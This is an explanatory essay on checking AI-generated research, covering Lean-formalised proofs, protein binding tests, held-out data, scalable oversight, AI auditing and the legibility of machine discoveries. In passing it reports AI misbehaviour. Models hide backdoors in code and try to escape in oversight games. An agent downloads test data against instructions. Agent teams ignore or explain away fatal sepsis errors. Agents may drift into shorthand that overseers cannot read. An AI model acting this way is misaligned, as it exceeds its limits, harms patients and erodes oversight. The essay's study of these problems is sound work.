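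Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents that rewrote the whole proof in Lean in 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines. Most of the errors found in the published work were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, but Axiom considered 34 departures from the published record serious enough to single out.

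The most substantial problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification depends. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. On the project site, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say that the team found an issue in a published argument and took another route.

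Supporters of machine checking can fairly point out that experts had relied on a flawed argument in one of the most important proofs of the last century. Defenders of human mathematics can reply that the classification survived. Perhaps the people who built it understood the subject well enough to reach true theorems even where their written steps failed. If so, understanding is a partial check, and a machine proof that nobody understands would lack that check.

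The formal statement also needs checking. According to Xena, it depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-written library, including those of the sporadic groups. As of November 12, 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof can rule out some errors but not others. If the definition of one sporadic group mistakenly described some other group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But a definition so loose that it fitted extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove, just as leaving out "prime" did for Goldbach's conjecture.

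### The October release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with new results on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 open problems, and that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three came with Lean code. Leech and colleagues add that 14 more manuscripts needed repairs, which they call normal for mathematics at this level.

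OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it formalised many of the proofs and will add more. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%, but noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, with no restrictions, but its Lean code proves a corollary that is impressive in itself but weaker than the claimed theorem. OpenAI had supplied the code with the papers and never claimed that it proved every main theorem, but readers who saw "Lean" could easily assume that it did.

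Xena sees no reason to expect that the remaining checks will fail. They simply take time, and people have to do some of them.

A kernel also can't show whether a result is new or worth having. When Claude found a result about the Riemann zeta function, its subagents reviewed the proofs, looked for counterexamples, proved the result again from scratch and searched 54 papers to see whether someone else had found it first. Two staff mathematicians then examined how it related to earlier work while another employee and Claude formalised the result, according to Anthropic. Lean could replace some of the proof checking, but not the literature search or the comparison with earlier work.

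Many of the October papers are also hard to read. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician's social media account, quotes Melissa Lee of Monash University on a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports excitement among mathematicians and fear for peer review. Referees cannot easily tell a badly written correct proof from a wrong one, so formal proofs are most valuable for the papers that are hardest to read.

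People can take responsibility for such proofs without having thought of them. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company's system generated the arguments for an earlier set of ten results, while staff helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean code and took responsibility for their correctness.

### What was different about four colours

The strategy behind Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem fits in a paragraph. Suppose some map needs five colours, and take the smallest such map. That map must contain at least one arrangement of neighbouring regions from a certain long list. For each arrangement, a computer confirmed that the map could be shrunk and still need five colours. But we started with the smallest such map, so no map needs five colours.

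A reader can follow this without examining any of the arrangements. Mathematicians worried about whether the program had checked them correctly, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that a proof assistant checked in full.

A typical October result with a faithful Lean statement has a better check than anything Appel and Haken had, but there may be nobody who can explain the proof in one paragraph. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results, so outsiders often cannot learn much from the search either.

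### Proteins that bind

Empirical science has no equivalent of the kernel that checks a formal proof, and the closest thing to one is a physical test that is quick, cheap and hard to dispute. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, and about 11% of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*.

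In a typical binding test, technicians fix the target molecule to a sensor, wash the designed protein over it and measure how much sticks. The result depends on concentration. In the simplest case, the share of target molecules with a protein attached is

c / (c + K),

where c is the protein's concentration and K measures how weakly it binds. If K is 100 units, a concentration of 1,000 units will occupy about 91% of the targets, but a concentration of 10 will occupy only about 9%. A protein may therefore pass the test at a concentration that no patient could tolerate.

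Passing the test shows that this protein sticks to this target under these conditions. The protein may still attach to the wrong part of the target and leave its function unchanged. It may also stick to other molecules, break down in the blood or provoke the immune system. The test also doesn't show why some designs bound and others did not, so it gives little guidance for the next target.

The 11% rate is still useful because a laboratory can test a hundred designs and keep the eleven or so that stick, without anyone having to trust the model's reasons for any one of them. In long clinical trials, the same rate would mean about eight failed trials for each success, all of them involving patients. Agents will do best in fields where tests are cheap enough that most guesses can fail.

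The test can also be wrong. If it gave a positive result for 1% of the proteins that do not bind, roughly one of those eleven successes would be false. Repeating the test on the successes would remove most such errors, unless something about a protein caused the same false signal every time.

### Data that the agents have not seen

Many findings come from existing data, and a large team of agents can test so many hypotheses on the same data that some false ones will appear true by chance. Suppose agents test 10,000 false hypotheses on one set of patient records and count a result as significant if chance alone would produce it at most 5% of the time. About 500 will look like discoveries, and each may come with sound code and a plausible explanation.

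Researchers can guard against this by holding out part of the dataset before the search begins and letting the agents work only on the rest. They then test the 500 apparent discoveries on the held-out data. Because these passed the first time only by chance, each has a 5% chance of passing again at the same threshold, so only about 25 should remain. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests removes nearly all of those as well. At 0.05 / 500 = 0.0001, the expected number of false passes falls to 0.05.

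Held-out data are no longer an independent test if an agent sees that its hypothesis failed, adjusts it and tries again. If each test has a 5% false-positive rate, an agent that tried 20 independent variants of a false idea would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of passing at least once. So somebody other than the agents should control access to the data, run each test once and record how many hypotheses the agents submitted, because readers need that number to judge the winning hypothesis.

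In the kidney example, the laboratory should also divide the data by patient rather than by cell. The data agent has 100,000 cells from each kidney sample. If the laboratory puts some of a patient's cells in the search set and others in the held-out set, a quirk of that patient will appear in both and look like a discovery.

However secure the lock, testing a result on the locked half of the data cannot expose a fault that runs through the whole dataset. If the hospital had stored all the healthy kidneys for longer than the diseased ones, the extra storage time could have changed the activity of certain genes, and the difference would appear just as clearly in the locked half. Data from another hospital would be a better test, as the second research group's data were for Kosmos's claim about ageing neurons.

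### Is passing the test enough?

Medicine offers the best argument that checking a result is enough, even when nobody understands it. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, as Heidari and Mohseni point out, and few patients would have preferred to wait. A good trial measures directly whether people get better, while an explanation is at most a reason to expect that they will.

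Explanations can also mislead, even when they are easy to follow. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so in the 1980s doctors gave survivors drugs such as flecainide to suppress them. When a large trial compared flecainide and a similar drug with a placebo, patients on the drugs died at more than twice the rate. Requiring doctors to understand the reasoning behind a treatment before using it would not have ruled out these drugs.

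But the same case counts against relying on a test. The drugs had passed a test by suppressing irregular heartbeats, but it was the wrong test, and only a longer trial that counted deaths exposed the harm. A stack that optimises whatever a laboratory can measure quickly could repeat this mistake many times.

A test covers only the conditions that people tried, but knowing how something works helps them work out which other conditions are dangerous. Terfenadine, once a popular hay fever drug, was safe for most people at normal doses, but it could cause fatal heart rhythms in patients who also took certain antibiotics or antifungal drugs. Researchers found that these drugs block a liver enzyme that breaks terfenadine down, so it builds up in the blood. Knowing this, doctors could predict trouble from any drug that blocks the same enzyme, even if nobody had yet tried it with terfenadine.

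Heidari and Mohseni argue that people who use something nobody understands lose some of their ability to anticipate and correct the consequences. Even an AI system with an excellent record may not stay accurate in a new domain. They would still allow the use of a treatment that has passed its trials, with a label saying that it lacks an explanation.

The objection has less force in mathematics, because a proof holds for every case its statement covers, including those nobody will ever try. If nobody understands the proof, the main loss is the new ideas that understanding it would have led to. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood their ideas could do many new things with them, some of practical value.

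For a drug against gene B, the loss would be more immediate. A successful trial could justify giving it to patients like those who took part. If one of these patients later needed an antibiotic that no trial participant had taken, her doctor could not judge from the trial result alone whether the combination was safe. He would also need to know how the body clears the drug.

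## Using AI systems to oversee other AI systems

Many research claims have no quick test, so someone has to read the work and judge it. FARS, the autonomous system whose papers Pal and Mueller studied, ran for about 417 hours in early 2026 and wrote 166 papers, or about one every two and a half hours. A scientist who spent one working day on each paper would need about 33 weeks to review them all.

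A common proposal is to let AI reviewers read everything and have people check the reviewers. Suppose the kidney stack makes 1,000 claims in a week and the AI reviewers reject 100 of them. The doctor's team then examines a random 60 of the 900 that passed. If 5% of the passed claims were wrong, the sample would contain at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). The team can therefore estimate how many wrong claims the reviewers miss without reading all 900. But this works only if the team can recognise a wrong claim.

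### A chain of overseers

If a reviewer has to be as capable as the system it reviews, people will find the reviewer just as hard to check. Nested oversight is meant to avoid this by increasing capability in small steps. People start with a weak model they trust and use it to oversee a somewhat stronger one. If that goes well, they trust the stronger model and use it to oversee the next.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a chain would succeed. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent trying to get past it, and measured skill with Elo ratings, the system chess players use. An overseer whose rating in the game is d points below its opponent's wins with probability

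1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

Equal players each win half the time, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

Each model also has a general rating, taken from a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Engels and colleagues expected that as the general rating rises, skill at a particular game would not improve until a model is capable enough to play at all, would then improve steadily, and would stop improving once the model plays perfectly, as is possible in noughts and crosses.

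A chain of overseers, in which each model oversees a somewhat stronger one, can do better than a single overseer if the task favours the overseer when both sides are equally capable. Suppose the strongest model is 400 Elo points above the one people trust, and each point of general skill adds one point of skill in the oversight game. If neither role has an advantage, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 24% of the time, but both must succeed, so the chain works only 6% of the time. If the overseer instead has a 400-point advantage between equals, a single step succeeds 50% of the time, a two-step chain 58% and a three-step chain 56%. Even when the task favours the overseer, too many steps make the chain less likely to succeed.

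Language models played four such games. For a gap of 400 points in general skill, Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates with the best number of steps:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that another model hid in a program | 10.0% |
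| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. More encouragingly, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were hardly more persuasive. In Backdoor Code, greater general skill helped the model hiding the fault more than the model looking for it.

These are low success rates for a safety method, especially one that people would use again with every new generation of models. Even if oversight failed only 1% of the time, and one failure were enough to lose control, the chance of keeping control would fall to half after about 69 rounds. However, the estimates come from simplified games, and the study tested only single steps and calculated the results for chains of steps. The opponents were also instructed to deceive. An agent that makes an honest mistake is not trying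 to hide it, although a reviewer with the same blind spot may still miss it.

### Work that a weaker checker can follow

Builders can also make the work easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on grade-school math problems. A strong model wrote solutions, and a much smaller one judged whether they were correct. The researchers rewarded the strong model for correct solutions that the small one accepted. They also trained a version of the strong model to write convincing wrong solutions, so that the small model could learn to reject them.

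As training went on, human judges with limited time also got better at telling whether the honest model's solutions were right, although only the small model had checked solutions during training. When the researchers instead rewarded only correctness, the solutions became harder to follow, and judges with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes.

The model trained to be checkable gained only about half as much accuracy as the one trained purely to be correct. Today's models solve such problems easily, so that figure is a poor guide to how much accuracy would be lost in research. The conflict between accuracy and checkability remains, because rewarding a system only for results gives it no incentive to write for its readers.

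Builders might avoid much of this drawback by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution for the checker without changing the answer. The danger is a mismatch like the one between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code. If the second model repairs a faulty step without flagging it, the checker will approve an argument the first model didn't make.

### Can AI systems judge research?

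Reviewers of research also have to decide which projects are worth doing, and neither a proof checker nor a laboratory can settle that in advance. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the one in each pair that the researchers preferred.

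The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Most models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about plus or minus ten percentage points, so even Fable 5 may have been little better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the top models on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance on this one.

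The 77% figure somewhat overstates how well people do. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs where the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five, so the 77% applies to fairly clear cases. Fable 5 also reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that people had about ten minutes per proposal, while the models had little room to think and no web search, so neither may have had enough to form a considered opinion.

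*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reports a similar result from a test in which 14 models chose between possible next steps in a project. The models averaged about 51% on research questions and either 58% or 36% on engineering questions, depending on how the questions were constructed.

Models can do well at goals they can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten problems that public benchmarks can score, including deception and flattery. The agents proposed training methods and data, and their strongest methods significantly reduced the problems they targeted. So a lab could have agents that make progress on whatever a benchmark measures, but reviewers that cannot tell which research matters.

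Reviewers who judge AI research proposals by how well they are written will tend to overrate them. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature available up to 2025. Experts then compared some of these with human papers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success.

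### When every agent leaves it to another

Adding reviewers may not help if each one assumes somebody else will deal with a problem. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that teams of AI agents often behave this way. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, sending one home cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

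The researchers asked the agents for a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating at least 27 of them would bring the average to at least $1,445. The agents had to choose between safety and savings, and the researchers compared the choices of a single agent with those of a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

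With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. A more capable model does not always have a larger gap. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points.

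The teams seem to have done worse because their agents more often missed the harm or failed to act on it. In the transcripts, an agent with one module to write often did not run the whole program, so it never saw patients being sent home with sepsis. Team agents that did see the problem were more likely than single agents to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Srinivasan and colleagues recorded whether anyone in each run had tested the whole program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it. Across the models, the single agent's average advantage was 24 points, but it was 4 points among runs that were alike in these three respects. The link was much weaker in the news task, so this explanation does not cover every case.

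Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, whether the reviewers were specialists, fellow programmers or the manager. Neither did telling the reviewers to look for safety problems or adding a group chat. Results were better when one agent was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any part of it, although the benefit varied between models. The most reliable arrangement combined this safety lead with a written statement of what safety required, but one model's news team still remained 8 points behind its single agent.

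The same idea also worked for writing consulting proposals. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored worse on ethics than a single agent, but they scored better than the single agent when an independent ethics lead with authority over the team was added.

All the models in the study were Claude models, and a Claude model classified the transcripts, so other companies' agents may behave differently. Even so, a research stack needs an agent or person with the authority to stop the work, who checks whether gene B is a sound recommendation even if the literature, data and protein agents all do their own jobs properly.

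### Tools for the people in charge

Human oversight also has to be assigned to someone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. Some overseers correct individual outputs as they appear. Others look at many outputs over weeks and change the system itself, and compliance officers make sure everyone follows the rules. People in these roles need different information, so one screen will not suit them all.

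Pal and Mueller built AI Scientist Mission Control for someone watching a whole body of work. It groups a system's papers by topic and shows how their scores and recurring faults change over time. About three-quarters of the 103 FARS papers in their case study had review scores between 5 and 6, which the tool labels acceptable. One chart plots each paper's novelty against its score, so a scientist can start with papers that rank high on both.

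Both measurements are weak. The scores come from an AI reviewer, and a paper counts as novel if its keywords are rare in the collection, so a nonsense term such as "vegetative electron microscopy" would make a paper look highly original. Pal and Mueller intend the tool to help experts decide what to read, but have not yet formally evaluated it with experts.

DiscoveryAgent lets a scientist follow a single investigation much more closely. The system has two nested loops (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, *DiscoveryAgent*, 2026). The outer loop chooses a hypothesis. In the inner loop, a director agent tests it by sending one query at a time to agents that search the literature or analyse data. Each agent returns a written report, which the director uses to decide what to ask next. When the round ends, the scientist can inspect the evidence and then accept, edit or replace the next hypothesis.

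The system also saves a checkpoint after every query, with the agents' conversations, the results so far and the exact state of the code. The scientist can return to this provenance record, or restart from it, if something goes wrong. Because nobody wants to read all of it, separate audit agents answer questions about it. In their usual mode they can read the record but not change it.

In one of the project's own experiments, the audit agents traced suspicious results in a protein model to test data that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded against instructions. The researchers identified the round where this happened, went back to the checkpoint before it, tightened the restrictions and ran the later rounds again.

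Queen and colleagues also tested the auditors on planted errors. They took 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent project, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked the auditors to find the altered ones. They measured performance with F1, which reaches 1 only if an auditor flags every altered claim and flags no unaltered ones. The strongest auditor scored 0.965 with the full record, but only 0.268 with the report alone.

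How the record is organised also matters. Auditors did worse with records from Kosmos and from an ordinary coding agent than with DiscoveryAgent's, and the weaker auditors fell further behind. In one Kosmos claim, the share of the data that included a certain measurement had been altered from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they consulted pointed to another file for the true number instead of including it. A well-organised record thus helps weaker auditors without any special training of the system that did the research.

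People did better with audit agents too, in a very small trial. Eight reviewers each had an hour to find errors planted in a paper that DiscoveryAgent had produced. Four had the paper and its code, and found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent, and found an average of 3.50. This second group reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched a planted error. The other 19 may have been real errors or false alarms.

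That is a large difference, but the trial cannot separate the effect of the audit agent from that of the extra records. The planted errors were also misstatements of what the code or logs contained, so an auditor could find them by checking each statement against the code or logs. That check would not catch a bad analysis that was reported accurately.

Scientists who used the system also had to correct its judgement. An economist had to keep steering it away from causal claims the data could not support. A computational biologist compared the work to supervising a graduate student early in their training. In a protein prediction task, the version steered by a scientist did slightly better than the autonomous one. The median correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements was 0.551 with steering and 0.531 without. Queen and colleagues caution that steering may not explain all of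 the steered version's lead over other systems, because budgets and models differed.

### Can people read what agents write to one another?

A record is useful only if people or their auditors can understand it. For now, many agents write to one another in ordinary English. In the sepsis study, agents could not see one another's reasoning and communicated only through messages and shared files. Another model could read the transcripts well enough to identify agents that passed a problem on, and it was required to quote their words as evidence. DiscoveryAgent's query reports and its memory of earlier findings are also in English.

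Even a clear message can give a false impression. In one round, DiscoveryAgent reported comparing groups of paralogs, genes that arose as copies of the same ancestral gene. An audit later found that it had grouped the genes by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes beginning with "CD" as related, although many are not. A biologist who read "paralogs" in the report would have understood the word but been wrong about what the system had done.

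Messages also omit details. The agent that runs DiscoveryAgent's analyses sends the director a short summary, and when the director's conversation grows too long, a model condenses the earlier part. This keeps the discussion readable, but someone who reads only the discussion relies on two rounds of summarising. Anyone who needs the details can consult the code and checkpoints.

Agents may not keep writing plainly, even though companies trained their underlying language models to write for people. If builders trained a team of agents only on whether its research succeeded, the agents might develop shorthand that works well for them but means little to anyone else. The 2024 experiment gives some reason to expect this, since rewarding only correct answers made solutions harder to follow. Builders could also reward clear messages, but this might reduce performance.

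### Who reviews the reviewers?

If AI reviewers can be wrong, they need reviewers of their own, and so on without end. Eventually people have to trust an AI system that nobody has checked, or rely on a person who cannot follow the work. Adding another reviewer built on the same model would not help much, because it would tend to make the same mistakes.

Defenders of AI oversight can reply that a reviewer can be imperfect and less capable than the worker, as long as it is better at judging than the worker is at misleading. This is possible because reviewing can be much easier than the work itself, as when one agent searches for a proof and a small program checks it. The results from Engels and colleagues support this principle but also show that whether it holds depends on the task. An overseer may have the advantage when it can compare a claim with a record, but lose it when it has to decide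 whether a research idea is good.

The chain of reviewers can also end in a test rather than another opinion. An experiment's results can contradict every reviewer. People can also measure how well a reviewer catches errors by planting some, as Queen and colleagues did, even if they could not have found those errors themselves. If the doctor's team alters 40 numbers in the agents' reports and the reviewer catches 36, the reviewer's true detection rate for that sort of error is probably between 77% and 96%.

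Planted errors are informative only if they resemble real ones. Changing a number is easy, but planting a subtly unpromising hypothesis is much harder, because researchers often disagree about which hypotheses are unpromising. So people can test reviewers most easily on the mistakes that reviewers already catch best.

People can sometimes correct an AI reviewer directly. In the DiscoveryAgent trial, an audit agent reported a numerical error in the paper, and a participant pointed to a figure that supported the original number. The agent then recognised that it had confused two quantities and withdrew the complaint. The participant had not redone the analysis, but knew enough to see that the objection might be wrong.

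Someone without that knowledge could only have accepted the agent's verdict. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so. In *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight as AI lands*, Leonel, Du and Eyal (2026) ask how scientists can stay meaningfully engaged with opaque systems, since being present is not enough. A doctor who signs off on gene B because three AI reviewers approved it is present but not meaningfully engaged. To overrule them, she would need time to examine the evidence, the authority to stop the project and enough biology to recognise a bad reason for going ahead.

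## Turning machine results into explanations people can use

The doctor in the kidney example would have to understand the case for gene B before she could overrule three AI reviewers. In *The Legibility Problem*, the computational biologist Matthew Carter doubts that future AI scientists will always explain their findings in terms people can follow. The findings may rest on concepts that do not match ours, or come in a form that suits other AI systems better than human readers.

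Carter starts with chess, where people can no longer beat the top programs. The World Computer Chess Championship ended in October 2024 for that reason, and because the organisers saw no research value in making the programs stronger. Grandmasters study the programs' moves, including ones they cannot fully explain. A chess program has to follow the rules of the game, but an AI scientist might change the concepts a field uses, as germ theory and quantum mechanics did. Scientists took generations to absorb those changes, and Carter thinks AI could bring similar ones within years or months.

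A discovery may also be "stranded" because AI systems produce more than any human institution can read. As a remedy, Carter proposes a "translation layer" between AI science and human science. It would need places where people can store and question AI findings, and systems that explain results instead of discovering them.

Explaining a machine's result is a different problem from seeing inside a neural network. A reader can see every step of a Lean proof and still not understand why the theorem is true. But the doctor could understand an argument about gene B without knowing anything about the network that produced it.

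Doctors prescribe lithium and the diabetes drug metformin without a full account of how they work, so Carter goes too far in writing that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed." Carter himself uses metformin as an example, and points out that people could at least trace it back through a long chain of human experiments.

The physicist Mario Krenn has a similar fear about his own field. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), he expects computers to find solutions, probably soon, that physicists cannot understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science". But he also thinks tools, possibly AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable parts.

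### Quantum experiments drawn as graphs

Krenn's programs design quantum optics experiments, including some that no human physicist had managed to find. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) recall that understanding why such a design worked usually took weeks. Krenn's group then built a new program, Theseus, around de Regt's idea of seeing a theory's consequences without exact calculation. Theseus represents an experiment as a graph (dots joined by lines) and removes every line the experiment doesn't need.

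In a simple version, each dot is a detector, and each line is a crystal that may emit a pair of photons, one towards each of the two detectors it joins. The line's colour marks a property of the photons. Physicists keep only the runs in which every detector registers exactly one photon. On the graph, such a run corresponds to a set of lines that touches every dot exactly once.

Suppose a physicist wants four photons in a superposition of "all blue" and "all red". Four detectors a, b, c and d form six pairs, and each end of a line can have either colour, so there are 24 possible lines. Theseus starts with all of them and adjusts their strengths until the graph produces the right state. It then deletes a line, adjusts the others again, and continues until it can delete no more. Four lines are enough:

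- blue lines from a to b and from c to d;
- red lines from a to c and from b to d.

Together, the two blue lines touch every dot once and give four blue photons. The two red lines give four red ones. A blue line and a red line always share one dot and miss another, so no run that counts can mix the colours.

A physicist who sees this can build on it without any calculation. The lines from a to d and from b to c are still free, and making both green gives a superposition of three states instead of two, with no mixtures.

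She can also see that the idea stops working with six detectors. She could arrange three blue and three red lines in a hexagon with alternating colours. But if three green lines pair up the corners without using the sides, at least one must join opposite corners. One blue side and one red side then join the other four corners in pairs, which makes an unwanted mixture of all three colours. She would have to find a way to cancel it.

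Krenn and Champion describe a real case of this kind. The program Theseus solved a problem about heralded entanglement, in which physicists know from a separate signal that they have produced entangled particles. The solution was for qubits, which have two basic states, but the group immediately recognised the structure that made it work and extended it to particles with more states. They still use the program's generalisations for most of their design work.

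Theseus searched from the start using graphs, which people had chosen and physicists could already read, so its results did not need translating. A translation layer may often lack this advantage. The method also depends on the answer being small. If an experiment needed a graph with at least 5,000 lines, removing the unnecessary ones would not make it readable.

### Grandmasters learn from AlphaZero

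Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so it didn't need human ideas about good play. Been Kim, a researcher at the company, wanted to know whether people could learn some of what it had learned. Kim, Lisa Schut and colleagues first searched the network's activity for patterns that distinguished the sequences of moves AlphaZero selected from those it rejected. They treated each pattern as a possible concept.

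Many of these concepts would have been useless for teaching, so the researchers filtered them twice. They dropped any concept that a weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn from example positions. They also compared AlphaZero's games with human games to find concepts that people did not already use.

Four top grandmasters then solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. The researchers did not explain the concepts in words, and there may have been no words for some of them. Kim had borrowed an idea from education research, the "zone of proximal development", which is the range of things a learner can almost do alone.

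The players' comments suggested that they understood some of the reasons for AlphaZero's moves, but as Newsroom America notes, it is hard to tell how fully they did. Only four players took part, and a player might improve just by getting used to the kind of move AlphaZero tends to make. To rule this out, researchers could have other grandmasters practise on AlphaZero positions unrelated to the concept and compare the two groups.

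The teaching is also easier in chess than it would be in a laboratory. A puzzle takes minutes, and AlphaZero can supply as many as the researchers want. Science has no obvious equivalent. A chemist could perhaps practise by guessing which of two molecules binds more tightly, but she would also have to justify her method to other chemists, and an intuition formed from 200 examples would not satisfy them.

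### A proof that other people rewrote

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which are square tables of numbers, takes about n³ multiplications by the ordinary method. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. He reduced the total for larger matrices to about n^2.81 by applying this method repeatedly to blocks of them. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. By the summer of 2026, researchers had shown that it is at most about 2.371.

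OpenAI's October release lowered this to 9/4, or 2.25, with a formal proof in Lean. The argument showed that fast methods exist but did not construct one, as *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) explains. Several researchers soon rewrote the argument.

Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, connects the key step to an old obstacle. In the 1980s Strassen studied an efficient calculation that contains small matrix products sharing some of their data. Merging them into one large product would have given a much better bound, but they couldn't be merged directly because a label that numbers rows in one product numbers columns in another. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd called such labels "schizophrenic". Strassen worked around the conflict by giving up some of the structure, and later researchers spent more than three decades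 reducing the loss.

Li extracts from OpenAI's preprints an "untwisting lemma", which shows that the products can merge after all. We need many copies of the calculation, and the loss becomes negligible as the number of copies grows. Applied to Strassen's original calculation, the lemma improves his bound from 2.479 to

3 log 4 / log 6 ≈ 2.321.

So one new step, applied to a calculation that specialists had known since 1987, beats all the refinements that came in between.

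Pass makes a different part of the proof visible. Suppose we want to multiply a polynomial A = a₀ + a₁z by four numbers, P₁ to P₄. (In the real construction these are polynomials too.) Instead of four multiplications, we do three:

A(P₁ − zP₂), A(P₂ − zP₃), A(P₃ − zP₄).

Now multiply the second result by z and the third by z², and add all three. The middle terms cancel, which leaves

AP₁ − z³AP₄.

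The first term uses only the powers z⁰ and z¹, and the second only z³ and z⁴, so we can read off both. Subtracting AP₁ from the first result then gives AP₂, and the second result gives AP₃ in the same way, so we get four answers from three multiplications.

Nothing occupies z². OpenAI's proof used a gap like this to squeeze in part of one more product, and Pass generalises the trick so that c multiplications give c + 2 outputs. The price is that each input becomes slightly longer. After repeating the step in many variables, Pass can get as close as desired to the exponent

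(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

At c = 10 this is about 2.367, already just below the old record. When c is large, the two logarithms are close to 3/c and 2/c, so the expression approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. The result is an explicit algorithm, although its constants are so large that nobody would use it.

*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) sorts the proof into five ingredients and four rules for combining them. Its first worked example yields a bound of only 2.74, but a reader can follow every step. The paper also extends the result to rectangular matrices and to every number system in which division works, and proves that no combination of these ingredients can give a bound below 9/4. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) avoids one of the most abstract parts of the original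 argument. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) also constructs an algorithm.

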